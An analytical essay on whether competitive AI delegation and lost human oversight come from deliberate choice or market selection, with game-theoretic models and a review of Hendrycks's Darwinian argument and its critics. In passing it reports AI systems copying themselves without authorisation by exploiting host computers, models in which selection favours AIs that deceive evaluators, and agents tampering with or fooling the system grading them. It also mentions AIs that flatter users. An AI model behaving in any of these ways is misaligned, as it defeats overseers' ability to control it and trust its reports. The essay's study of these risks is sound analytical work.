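# Market selection and deliberate choice as causes of competitive AI delegation

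## Two explanations of why rivals hand decisions to AI

Competitive AI delegation happens when competing organisations hand decisions to AI systems. Companies can let software settle claims, set prices or approve loans, and armed forces, government offices and AI laboratories can do the same with their own decisions. Human oversight often shrinks at the same time, because human reviewers cost money and slow decisions down.

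There are two main explanations of why competing organisations hand decisions to AI. One is that they choose to, because each expects to fall behind if its rivals delegate and it does not. The other is that organisations that keep people in charge lose business and eventually disappear, leaving only those that delegated, whether or not anyone wanted this. Either way, few people end up overseeing the AI, but how soon that happens and how to prevent it depend on which explanation is true.

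### One insurer, two histories

Alder and Birch are invented motor insurers with 100,000 policies each, and Birch is Alder's only rival. Both use much the same AI system to read each claim and decide what to pay. At Alder, an examiner checks each decision before any money goes out. Birch has just stopped checking. Its claims now settle within an hour instead of four days, and it has used the wages it saved to cut its premiums.

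Alder's directors meet to vote on the checks, which occasionally catch a bad decision. Most of them like the checks, but they expect Birch to keep its lower price and customers to notice, and they calculate that Alder will earn more without examiners. They drop the checks that same month, before any customer has left. Some directors would have voted to keep the checks if they had been sure that Birch would resume checking.

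Now suppose the meeting never takes place, perhaps because Alder's founder believes in human checks or because nobody thinks to raise the matter. Alder carries on as before, and each year some of its customers move to Birch. By the time Alder is down to 60,000 policies and Birch is up to 140,000, the share of policies with a human check has fallen from half to 30 per cent, though neither firm has changed its practice. A few years later Alder closes and the share falls to zero, without anyone at Alder having decided to give up human checks.

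In both histories Alder is a *principal*, which is a firm, state or laboratory that can hand decisions made on its behalf to an AI system. *Delegation* is letting an AI system make decisions that people in the organisation used to make. *Human oversight* is people reviewing or approving AI decisions, or being able to stop them, which takes money or time. A principal can have both delegation and oversight, as Alder did at the start.

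A *payoff* is what a principal gets from a practice, given what its rivals do, such as profit for an insurer or security for a state. *Fitness*, a term from biology, here means the rate at which an organisation or practice grows, or at which others copy it, compared with the average of its population. Fitness does not measure merit, so Alder's checks may be very good for its policyholders and still leave Alder with low fitness.

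The boardroom history is a case of *deliberate choice*, in which a principal delegates because it expects to do better that way, given what it expects rivals to do. The history in which Alder closes is a case of *selection*, in which a practice spreads because the organisations that use it grow and survive more than others, even if no organisation changes its practice. Payoffs affect a deliberate choice only as far as the principal expects them, but differences in growth and survival drive selection whether or not anyone foresaw them. A practice can also spread by *imitation*. For example, Alder's managers might read that Birch had a good year and copy it without working out the consequences.

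### Adoption and adaptation

Economists argued over this distinction in the 1950s. Surveys in the previous two decades had found that some businessmen set prices by rule of thumb, adding up their costs, whereas textbooks assumed that they calculated the most profitable price. Some economists concluded that the textbooks were wrong, while others insisted that businessmen did calculate, more or less. Alchian (1950) replied in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that the theory did not depend on what businessmen were thinking.

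Alchian asked readers to imagine thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will soon be, even though no traveller knew about the petrol stations or changed course. An onlooker might mistake the luck of the travellers on that road for wisdom. In Alchian's terms, the environment had "adopted" them without their adapting to it.

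His example from business is closer to Alder's case. Suppose that wages rise, and every businessman tells an interviewer that he has not adjusted his workforce. The industry's average ratio of workers to capital can still fall, because firms that already employed fewer workers for each unit of capital now have lower costs than their rivals and are likelier to survive. The same process occurs in the history in which Alder closes, with examiners in place of workers. So even if every insurer in a survey denied cutting its human checks, the industry could still be losing them.

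The selection argument has two limits. According to Alchian, a firm needs only a positive profit to survive, not the largest possible one, and it earns that profit by being better than its actual competitors. He compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everybody loafs. So Alder can keep its examiners as long as enough customers will pay for them, or as long as Birch wastes money on something else. Alchian also distinguished the chance that a practice appears from the chance that it survives once it has appeared. Selection acts only on practices that somebody has tried, so it can explain why Birch's practice won but not why Birch tried it.

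Survival does not prove good judgement either. Alchian borrowed an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins until the winner of the first toss is level with the other player again. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. An insurer that drops its checks and thrives for a decade may have judged the risk correctly, or it may not have had its disaster yet.

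In 1953 Milton Friedman took the argument further, holding that economists may treat firms *as if* they maximised their expected returns, much as one can predict an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that the player knows the mathematics. He argued partly from selection. Firms that behave like maximisers, even out of habit or by chance, prosper and expand, while others lose resources and survive only with outside support. *The Maximization Debates*, a short and opinionated history of the dispute on the HET Website, objects that Friedman confused the profits firms aim at with the profits they make, when Alchian's argument needs only the latter.

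"As if" reasoning also has a more practical problem for anyone judging a case of delegation, because it doesn't distinguish between insurers that vote to drop their examiners and insurers that go bankrupt because they kept them. It may correctly predict that insurers will end up without examiners, but it can't be used to predict when this will happen or whether it will last.

The economist Edith Penrose attacked the whole comparison with biology in 1952. She thought that a theory of the firm that ignored people's wants and decisions left out the main cause. Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?* also draws attention to her political worry. Penrose wrote that attributing the growth of firms to laws of nature surrounds it with an aura of "naturalness" and even inevitability, and diverts attention from ethics and public policy. She also asked, in response to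 Alchian, where competition comes from if not from people seeking profits.

Alchian answered in 1953 that market selection works on realised profits, whatever anyone intended. He added that the theory did not need the biological analogy. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) recounts that he had included it because readers of a draft thought it would help. Penrose grew friendlier to evolutionary economics later in life.

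Each of them is right about part of Alder's story. Once Birch is cheaper, Alder's customers leave, whatever anyone's motives were. But Birch cut its premiums to win those customers, and Penrose said the analogy leaves out that kind of purpose.

### The elimination claim applied to AI

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden AI takeover, because machines become the more competitive alternative in almost every role. They write that decision-makers at all levels will face pressure to reduce human involvement, and that those who resist will "eventually be displaced by those who do not". This is a strong claim about selection. If it is true, an organisation that holds out will lose its place without preserving human oversight.

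Their detailed case is more cautious and combines selection with choice. Companies that maintain strict human oversight would "likely" be at a significant disadvantage, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive". Some of the other pressures they describe work through choice. They expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI may soon take over, which would erode human ability before AI had replaced anyone. Expectations alone could cause this, without any firm failing. They also expect investors to move capital towards businesses that run on AI, because AI systems are cheap to copy and human experts are not. This is a choice by investors, but it also leads to selection among firms, because those they pass over grow more slowly than their rivals.

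Kulveit and colleagues give no figures in this part of their argument for how many firms would fail or how soon. Their sentence about displacement is a hypothesis, and the pressures they list are also consistent with nearly all firms choosing to delegate to AI and hardly any closing.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a similar objection to Penrose's. Jedlička faults Kulveit and colleagues, among others, for describing only the feedback that makes the danger worse and omitting the feedback that would hold it back, in which people interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it.

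Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would coordinate to stop the process. They answer that companies that profit from AI will use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Jedlička is right that politics could turn out differently. But the image of an open door poorly describes the scenario in which Alder closes, because there the firm refuses to delegate to AI and fails as a result. Resistance would help Alder only if it changed the terms on which all insurers compete, for instance through legislation.

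### Speed, reversal and remedies

Alder's directors can end human checks in an afternoon, and if every board reasons alike, a whole industry might do so within months. Replacing a firm that keeps human checks generally takes longer, because its customers have to leave, its reserves have to run out, and it has to close or sell itself. This could take many years in a business where customers rarely switch.

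It also matters whether the firm still exists when conditions change. If Alder voted the checks away, it can vote them back as long as it can still find examiners, but if Alder has closed, someone must build a new firm that works the old way. In Alchian's example, when the petrol moves to a different road, travellers stranded on that road can drive on. The pattern of traffic then changes without anyone changing route, but only if some travellers are already on that road. A choice may also become as hard to undo as a bankruptcy if all insurers choose to stop training examiners.

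The two explanations differ most in their remedies. A director who votes to drop the checks only because Birch has dropped them might vote differently if the two firms had a dependable agreement. If selection is the cause, an agreement has to cover every firm that could take Alder's customers, including firms that nobody has founded yet. Persuading one insurer to keep its checks while the rest of the market drops them could backfire, since that insurer may be the next to close. A tax on unchecked decisions, liability for the bad ones, or a subsidy for examiners would help by changing which practices let a firm survive. These measures also alter what directors expect to earn, so they can influence choices as well. A subsidy that merely keeps Alder in business will not keep the examiners in work if the directors would rather do without them.

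Imitation lies between choice and selection. It changes what existing firms do, so it can work quickly, but it does not require anyone to think the decision through. Alchian gave it a large role in his theory. He argued that managers who cannot tell what will be profitable copy visibly successful firms, which also spares them a decision of their own that would be "inexcusable" if it went wrong. He doubted that firms could learn much from their own trials in a changing environment, because they cannot compare the results of different courses of action. If he was right, managers facing AI systems that change every few months have good reason to copy each other. A widely reported failure at Birch might then do more to preserve human checks at other firms than any calculation of average costs.

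Deliberate choice, imitation and market selection can all reduce oversight in the same industry. Suppose Birch drops its checks after careful study, ten smaller insurers copy Birch because it is growing, and Alder keeps its examiners and closes. There is then no single answer to whether insurers chose to delegate, but one can still ask how much each process contributed to the fall in oversight.

An analyst judging a real case first settles what competes, what varies and what gets copied. The answer may be firms, practices or, as the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued, AI systems themselves. The next step is to model delegation as a choice among rivals who anticipate each other, and to look for a set of choices that none of them would want to change alone. The analyst then runs the same payoffs through a selection process in which nobody anticipates anything, usually with the replicator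 equation, a rule for how practices gain and lose share. Testing these models against evidence involves separating the replacement of firms from change inside firms, estimating how fast replacement alone would remove human oversight, and using the record of financial markets to check which behaviour helps firms survive. States, armies and public administrations need a test of their own, and so do AI developers that hand research to AI. Before picking a remedy, the analyst finds out whether anyone can reverse the delegation. The remedy may make human oversight financially worthwhile through a tax, a liability rule or a legal duty, or it may keep human-run alternatives in existence and limit who competes with whom. The last step is to compare what the two mechanisms predict with what the evidence supports.

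## Decide what competes, what varies and what gets copied

Selection acts on a population, so anyone who attributes AI delegation to selection has to say which population they mean. The four main candidates are AI systems, working practices inside firms, whole firms, and states. They overlap, since states contain firms, and firms have working practices and use AI systems. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) describes selection as operating at several such levels at once. It compares a firm's routines to genes, because they store what the firm knows how to do, but adds that such knowledge also passes sideways between organisations.

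### One change, four populations

Imagine ten software firms of equal size in which AI systems write most of the code and programmers review it before it goes into use. One firm stops the reviews to release new versions faster, and within two years seven others have copied it. All ten are still in business, with about as many customers as before.

If the population is firms, human review declined because eight firms changed what they did, not because of selection. No firm closed or grew at another's expense.

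The result is very different if the population is working practices. Releasing code without review spread from one firm to eight, and human review nearly disappeared. Because existing firms changed their behaviour, this counts as imitation under the definitions used so far, or as deliberate choice where a firm worked out the consequences, though a biologist might call it selection among practices.

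Now suppose that five of the ten firms started with one AI system and five with another. The first system writes short changes with notes for the reviewer, and the second writes long changes that are hard to follow but usually work. A firm without reviewers has little use for the notes, so all eight firms that stopped reviewing end up with the second system. The firms' own buyers have carried out this selection among AI systems.

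If all ten firms are in one country, states are not competing, because only one is involved. Even if a neighbouring country required human review and lost its software industry as a result, that country would still exist.

So the claim that selection is driving out human review can be true of one population and false of another. A government that subsidised the last two reviewing firms to save them from bankruptcy would waste money protecting firms that were never in danger. The claim would be true of firms if the first firm had taken its rivals' customers until they closed.

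### Hendrycks's argument

The best-known argument that selection will shape AI comes from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023), he relies on three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated in 1970: individuals differ (variation), they pass on their characteristics to later generations (retention), and the fittest variants spread more successfully (differential fitness). *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) describes these conditions as a generally accepted summary, though it notes some dispute over how general they are, mostly about the role of chance. The conditions do not mention genes or living things, and neither does the Price equation, which describes how an average trait changes.

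Hendrycks thinks that AI development meets all three conditions. He expects many AI systems rather than one, because armies, companies and private users will give their systems different goals and limits. Developers build new systems from old ones, reusing designs and data, and imitate whatever worked for others. This counts as retention, which requires each version to resemble the one before but doesn't require reproduction. Some systems also spread much further than others. He gives the example of social media platforms, which keep and refine the recommendation algorithms that hook users and discontinue the rest. He adds that AI generations can be far shorter than biological ones.

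Hendrycks then argues that selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught, the second AI has more options and will generally do better. People are also less likely to switch off an AI when doing so would disrupt their business, so such AIs tend to remain in use.

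The last step extends the argument from AI systems to organisations. Hendrycks imagines a chief executive who lets an AI assistant draft emails, then manage the whole inbox, then make purchases. After months without an error, the executive checks its work less. The executive also notices that businesses with more restricted AI are falling behind, and hands over more. "Companies that resist these trends don't stand a chance," Hendrycks writes, and he expects the same competition among nations. In a longer version from the same year, he writes that companies and countries that resist "will simply be outcompeted".

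### Which AI systems spread, and which organisations survive

The claim about which AI systems spread is separate from the claim about which organisations survive. Hendrycks checks Lewontin's conditions for AI systems, but the claim about organisations needs its own check. For that claim to hold, firms would have to differ in how much human oversight they keep, stick to their practices for years, and grow or fail because of those practices.

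Either claim can be true without the other. The insurers Alder and Birch used much the same AI system, so no AI system was displacing another, but Alder still closed. In the software example, one AI system displaced another and every firm survived.

In Hendrycks's example of web browsers, a product died out while its maker survived. Internet Explorer lost its users to better browsers, and Microsoft retired it in 2022. Microsoft's newer browser uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

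The story about the chief executive is also weaker evidence for elimination than it first appears. The executive delegates after seeing the AI perform well and rivals pull ahead, which is deliberate choice, perhaps with some imitation, and the executive's own firm never closes. The firms that do fail appear in a single sentence, without an example or a failure rate. Hendrycks also writes that platforms are outcompeted if they refuse addictive methods, but he does not name one. His claim about organisations may still be correct, but his evidence is mostly about AI systems.

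### Breeding and blind selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich dispute the claim about AI systems. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing. Predicting which traits will evolve requires knowing who controls reproduction. So far, people decide which AI systems to develop, release and copy.

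Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of "natural selection". He shows that AI is subject to it in Lewontin's broad sense, which includes breeding. He then predicts selfish AIs, but they think selfishness would follow only from blind selection, in which no intelligent agent does the selecting. They also argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, an idea they take from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Animals inherit mostly from their parents and change in small steps, whereas AI developers borrow features from rival systems and make large changes whose effects they can partly foresee.

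They don't claim that AI under human control is safe. People also breed fighting dogs, and an army might select the AI systems that are best at killing. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs which "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision, could be a grave danger.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), thinks ecosystem scenarios are further away than the three scientists suggest. They answer in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that AI systems have already replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the computers that hosted them. They concede that evolution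 did not produce these abilities, but think the abilities make an ecosystem scenario possible. Analysts should therefore check who controls copying in each case rather than assume that people do.

Breeding can also go wrong while people are still in charge. Müller and colleagues note that evaluators judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, so they may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which largely agrees with Boudry and Friederich, predicts that selection for usefulness will produce AIs that flatter their users rather than dominate them. This prediction is reassuring about AI takeover but less so about oversight, because a manager whose AI always agrees with him may see no need for a human reviewer.

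### Whether the breeders are free to choose

The best reply to Boudry and Friederich's objection about breeding is that competition may leave breeders little choice. Hendrycks anticipated the objection and answered that people nominally in control often have to select whatever keeps them competitive. He therefore saw little point in distinguishing artificial from natural selection in the AI industry.

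Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite economic competition. Passengers care about safety, so airlines compete on it, and regulators and courts punish lapses. The market can also help to remove a firm for being too careless, as it did with Pan Am. The bombing of one of its flights over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

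The aviation example refutes the idea that competition always erodes safety, but it is less useful as a guide to AI delegation. Airline passengers have an obvious interest in arriving alive, whereas an insurer's customers may never find out that an AI misjudged their claims. Unreviewed software may also harm people who aren't customers. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has far more uses and engineers understand it less well, but they don't think either difference would make AIs selfish.

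Hendrycks's reply also has a weakness, because it depends on his less well-supported claim about organisations. Competition forces a company to pick the riskier AI only if picking the safer one would drive it out of the market. As Alchian pointed out, a firm can survive on any positive profit, so a cautious one might last for years. We can find out how free companies are to choose only by looking at what happens to the cautious ones.

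Human oversight can disappear without any AI wanting power. Boudry and Friederich's argument is about whether AIs will become selfish. Even if they are completely right, Alder may still close, because an obedient and useful AI may be an even better reason to dismiss the examiners.

### Models that include people's choices

The economist Tyler Cowen complained in April 2023 that Hendrycks had drawn extreme conclusions without a formal model. In the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, Cowen asked for a model with two features. The first was that people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days. People already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, and Cowen doubted that most want ruthless assistants. The second was that people can discipline AIs, as they do employees, with contracts that reward results. In economic theory, such contracts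 can work perfectly if the agent doesn't mind risk, but an agent that dislikes risk will shirk to some extent. If AIs shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them.

Two models from 2026 come close to what Cowen wanted. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI programs that design their successors, while people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. That allocation is the program's fitness. Fitness need not rise over time, but it reaches the highest attainable level if it has an upper limit and every program has some minimum chance of producing a line of descendants like itself.

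Harris then supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of its real usefulness and its success in deceiving the people who evaluate it, so selection favours both. People would get AIs that please them, as Cowen expected, but the AIs would do so partly by deceiving them. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models people and AIs as evolving together. An AI that helps people has fewer resources left for multiplying. Helping can still benefit the AI, because copies of the same AI are liable to fail together, and people may choose to restore AIs that have helped them. The AI benefits this way only if people can recognise helpful AIs and AIs still need people to recover.

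However, recognising them takes effort, and everyone shares the benefits. People who make the effort can therefore lose out to those who don't, and careful selection of AIs dies out. This makes precise the worry that breeders under competition are not free to choose.

Lo and Zhao also find that penalties have to be strong enough to discourage misbehaviour, but that if they are too strong, AIs that evade them or merely appear to comply do best. They mention a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

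Cowen was right that people's choices can favour helpful AIs, though in both models they do so only under certain conditions. Neither model includes competing firms, so we can't tell from them whether a firm that keeps its reviewers will survive.

### Five questions to ask

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators will struggle to use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until it has measurable thresholds. The same is true of the choice between populations, so answers to these questions should include numbers where possible, such as how many firms closed.

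1. Who are the members? An analyst should be able to list them, whether they are AI systems, practices, firms or states. If there is only one, such as a single tax office, nothing can outcompete it from within the population. Any change in its oversight must come from a decision inside it or an order from outside.

2. What varies among them? If every firm has the same review practice, selection among firms cannot change it. When they all drop it in the same month, the likely causes are a common decision, a new law or an update from a shared supplier.

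3. How do members pass it on? A firm can do this simply by keeping its practice from year to year. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to support the view that selection does not require offspring, which matters for firms and states because they rarely have any. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls change Darwinian when lineages keep their behaviour and only their shares of the population move. If firms switch practices every few months, differences in growth have no time to add up, and the analyst should look for choice or imitation instead.

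4. What removes a member, or makes it shrink? It might be bankruptcy, a takeover or the loss of customers. If nothing does, those that keep human oversight can carry on indefinitely, and the claim that they will be outcompeted fails. If members do disappear, the analyst still has to check that oversight was the reason, since firms also close through bad luck or because the owner retires.

5. Who does the selecting? For firms it may be customers or investors. For AI systems it may be the companies that buy them or the developers who train them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) names the training objective, the score that developers adjust a model to improve, as the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. If people do the selecting, one can try to change their minds, provided that they could choose differently and stay in business. If nobody does, there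 is nobody to persuade, and a remedy has to change the conditions that decide which members grow and which disappear.

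## Model delegation as a choice made by rivals who anticipate each other

If the firms in an industry survive and change their practices, the analyst needs a model of what each firm expected to gain. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, provides such a model. It can show whether a firm would delegate to AI even if its rivals did not, and whether all the firms would be better off if none of them delegated.

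### Writing down the game

A game consists of players, their options, and a payoff for each player under every combination of options. Here the players are the principals. A principal's choice may be yes or no, such as whether to keep human checks, or a matter of degree, such as the share of decisions that AI makes without review. The share of work that AI does is a separate quantity, because people may check some of that work.

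A principal may have reason to delegate to an AI system even without rivals. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) models a single principal who is unsure what an AI system believes and wants. In this framework, the decision to delegate depends on the AI's accuracy, how closely its aims match the principal's, and its reach, meaning the options it has and the problems it can take on. Trusting an AI with every kind of decision requires near-perfect alignment of aims, but handing over one kind of task can make sense even if the aims differ a good deal. So Alder might want to drop its checks even as a monopolist. In that case competition is not the cause, and a truce with Birch would not change Alder's decision.

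The analyst then adds how rivals' choices affect each payoff and specifies what each principal can observe and when. Alder may know that Birch has stopped checking, or it may see only Birch's lower price and have to guess the reason.

An AI system may also pursue something other than what its principal wants. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood therefore give principals and the AI agents acting for them separate payoffs in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. The principals in their games have already delegated everything, so an analyst who wants to explain why has to add an earlier stage in which each principal decides whether to delegate.

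### Nash equilibrium and dominant strategies

A *best response* is an option that gives a player at least as high a payoff as any other option, given what the other players do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one per player, that are all best responses to each other, so nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. A *dominant strategy* is a best response whatever the others do, and it is strictly dominant if it always gives a higher payoff than every alternative.

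Suppose Alder and Birch expect these yearly profits, in millions of pounds, with Alder's first:

| | Birch keeps checks | Birch drops checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder keeps checks** | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| **Alder drops checks** | 12, 5 | 7, 7 |

If only one insurer drops its checks, it can cut its premiums and win customers. If both do, they share the same customers at lower premiums. Dropping the checks is strictly dominant because an insurer gets 12 instead of 10 if its rival keeps the checks, and 7 instead of 5 if its rival drops them. Both insurers end up with 7 when they could have had 10, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

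Now suppose a supervisor fines any insurer £3 million for falling below the industry's normal practice. An insurer that drops its checks alone then earns 9 instead of 12, which is less than the 10 it gets by keeping them. If both drop their checks, normal practice has changed and neither pays a fine. This game has two Nash equilibria in pure strategies, one in which both insurers check and one in which neither does. Neither option is dominant, so each board's decision depends on what it expects the other to do.

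With the fine in place, Alder will keep its checks if it believes that Birch will, so a believable announcement may be enough to keep both firms checking. In the prisoner's dilemma, Alder would drop its checks even if it believed Birch's promise, so the firms need an enforceable agreement. To find out which game directors think they are in, an analyst could ask them, "If you were certain that your rivals would keep their checks, would you keep yours?" The Alder directors who would have voted differently if Birch had resumed checking saw themselves as playing the game with two equilibria.

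### Automation that costs firms their own customers

Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model an industry whose firms replace workers with AI. Each firm saves wages, but laid-off workers spend less, and every firm in the industry loses sales. The profit of firm *i* is

πᵢ = Π₀ + L(sαᵢ − ℓᾱ − kαᵢ²/2)

where

- Π₀ is the firm's profit if nobody automates
- L is the number of tasks in each firm
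- αᵢ is the share of its tasks that firm *i* automates, from 0 to 1, and ᾱ is the average share across all N firms
- s is the saving on each automated task, which equals the wage w minus the cost c of having AI do the task
- ℓ is the spending that the industry loses for each automated task
- k measures how steeply the cost of fitting AI into the firm rises as it automates more.

The lost spending is ℓ = λ(1 − η)w, where η is the fraction of lost wages that laid-off workers recover, for instance from new jobs, and λ is the fraction of income that workers spend on the industry's products.

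To find the equilibrium, consider a firm that automates slightly more. It gains s per task and pays an extra kαᵢ in integration costs. The industry average rises by only 1/N of the firm's own increase, so the firm bears only ℓ/N of the lost spending. It stops where s − ℓ/N − kαᵢ = 0, which gives

α (equilibrium) = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss and stop where s − ℓ − kα = 0:

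α (jointly best) = (s − ℓ)/k

Both formulas apply when the result lies between 0 and 1.

For example, let w = 1, c = 0.30, λ = 0.5, η = 0.30 and k = 1. Then s = 0.70 and ℓ = 0.5 × 0.70 × 1 = 0.35. The table also shows each firm's gain per task compared with a world without automation, as a fraction of the wage.

| | Share of tasks automated | Gain per task |
|---|---|---|
| Firms deciding together | 0.35 | 0.061 |
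| Two competing firms | 0.525 | 0.046 |
| Ten competing firms | 0.665 | 0.012 |

With ten firms, competition eliminates about four fifths of the gain they could have had. A firm that held back alone would do even worse. If one of the ten automated only 35 per cent of its tasks while the others stayed at 66.5 per cent, it would lose 0.038 per task compared with a world without automation.

Rivals' choices affect a firm's profit only through the average ᾱ. They raise or lower that profit, but they don't change how much the firm gains by automating one more task. The equilibrium rate is therefore a dominant strategy, and a firm can find it without predicting its rivals.

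In this example all ten firms still earn slightly more than they would without AI, but with other numbers firms can earn less. Suppose that AI costs 0.80 per task, so that s is 0.20, and that integration costs nothing. Two competing firms would each automate everything, because 0.20 exceeds each firm's half of the lost spending, 0.175. Each would then earn 0.15 less per task than if neither had automated.

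Falk and Tsoukalas also consider AI that produces more per task than a worker does. Each firm then automates more because it expects to take customers from the others, but all of them expand equally, so none gains market share. The jointly best rate of automation does not change, so better AI widens the gap between that rate and the one firms choose.

The characteristic sign of this trap would be falling profits during mass layoffs, since technology that cuts costs ordinarily raises profits. Falk and Tsoukalas wrote in March 2026 that layoffs were not yet large enough for this effect to be visible, and they present the model as describing a vulnerability. In its basic form, the model fixes the number of firms, so no firm goes out of business for delegating less.

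### If the harm is lost oversight

The harm in this model is lost consumer demand, which lowers the firms' own sales, whereas firms may bear none of the harm from lost oversight. To adapt the model, let α be the share of decisions that nobody checks and s the saving from not checking one. Suppose that each unchecked decision does an average harm of 0.35 to somebody.

If the harm falls on a policyholder who never finds out, it doesn't affect any insurer's profit. With s = 0.70 and k = 1 as before, each insurer leaves 70 per cent of decisions unchecked, whether there are two insurers or ten. They would choose the same rate if they decided together, so they have no reason to negotiate a lower one. Only someone who counts the harm to policyholders would prefer 35 per cent.

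The original algebra still applies if a scandal at one insurer makes customers distrust all of them equally, because the whole industry then bears the harm, as it does with lost demand. If courts make each insurer pay in full for its own mistakes, each one chooses 35 per cent without any agreement.

The model would need two other changes. In Falk and Tsoukalas's formula, a laid-off worker who finds an equally good job does not reduce demand. An examiner who finds an equally good job elsewhere still leaves Alder's claims unchecked, so η would no longer reduce the harm. In the formula, each automated task also does the industry the same amount of harm. Losing the first few examiners may hardly matter, but the last to leave may be the only people who could have noticed that the system had gone wrong.

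### Delegating to make rivals back down

A principal with rivals may also have reason to delegate a decision because doing so can change how those rivals behave, even if it saves no money or time. The economist John Vickers showed in 1985 that an owner who cares only about profit can earn more by hiring a manager who cares about something else.

Take two firms that sell the same product and have no costs. Each chooses a quantity, and the price is 1 − Q, where Q is the total. If both owners choose for themselves, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9.

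Now suppose one owner hires a manager and rewards him for profit plus a bonus of θ for each unit sold. The owner's best bonus is θ = 1/4, which leads the manager to produce 1/2. The other owner knows about the bonus, expects the manager to produce more, and cuts production to 1/4. The price falls to 1/4, but the firm with the manager earns 1/8 and its rival only 1/16. If both owners hire managers, the best bonus for each is 1/5, and each firm produces 2/5 and earns 2/25.

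*Delegation and Firms' Ability to Collude* (Lambertini and Trombetta, 1998) points out that this is another prisoner's dilemma. An owner earns more by delegating whether the rival does not delegate (1/8 against 1/9) or does (2/25 against 1/16), yet both owners would earn more if neither delegated. Owners lose a larger share of their profit as the number of firms grows. *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2011) shows that *n* firms earn n/(n² + 1)² each if all delegate, compared with 1/(n + 1)² if none does. With ten firms, each owner earns about an eighth of what it would earn without delegation.

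Owners sometimes want a less aggressive manager. Fershtman and Judd found in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) that when firms compete by setting prices for differentiated products, owners reward managers for selling less than profit alone would justify. A rival that sees a less aggressive competitor can raise its own price too.

An AI system could take the manager's role, and its objective would then do what the bonus did. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes a game in which people choose their AI agents' preferences before the agents bargain with each other, and warns that this could become a race to the bottom that destroys much of what they are bargaining over. But commitment can also favour restraint. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) examines users who adopt an AI whose rules visibly limit what it may do for them. Adopting such an AI can change how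 the other side behaves, even though that side has promised nothing.

Human oversight depends on whether the principal can still intervene. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes an agent with irreversible instructions as a commitment device. If Birch's directors can overrule their pricing AI, Alder may expect them to do so as soon as a price war becomes expensive, and therefore refuse to back down. Birch then has a reason to give up its power to intervene, even if keeping it would cost nothing.

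### What rivals can see

The commitment motive works only if rivals learn of the delegation and respond to it. In the example, the delegating owner gains because the rival cuts production from 1/3 to 1/4. If the rival doesn't know about the bonus and keeps producing 1/3, the manager produces 11/24 and the owner earns about 0.095, less than the 0.111 they would earn without a manager.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, showed that a secret contract cannot serve as a commitment if everyone knows that an ordinary contract would solve the owner's usual problems with the manager and that owner and manager have the same preferences over income and effort. He found exceptions when those conditions fail. Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with complements and substitutes*, describe field evidence that fits the theory. In industries where firms compete on quantity, revenue-based pay became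 more common as the industry grew more concentrated, but only after the law required firms to disclose executives' pay. They caution that such data measure contracts imperfectly, and that pay may shape competition as well as respond to it.

An insurer can announce that an AI settles its claims, but its rivals may have no way to verify how much authority the AI has. If Birch keeps its delegation secret, its motive is more likely to be cost or speed than commitment.

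The laboratory evidence is less favourable to the theory. In *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, Huck, Müller and Normann (2004) let owners choose between a contract that rewarded profit and one that added a sales bonus. The theory predicts that owners will choose the bonus, but they rarely did, and Huck and colleagues consider their behaviour rational. A bonus raises an owner's profit only if the rival's manager responds by producing less, so an owner who doubts that this will happen is right to avoid it.

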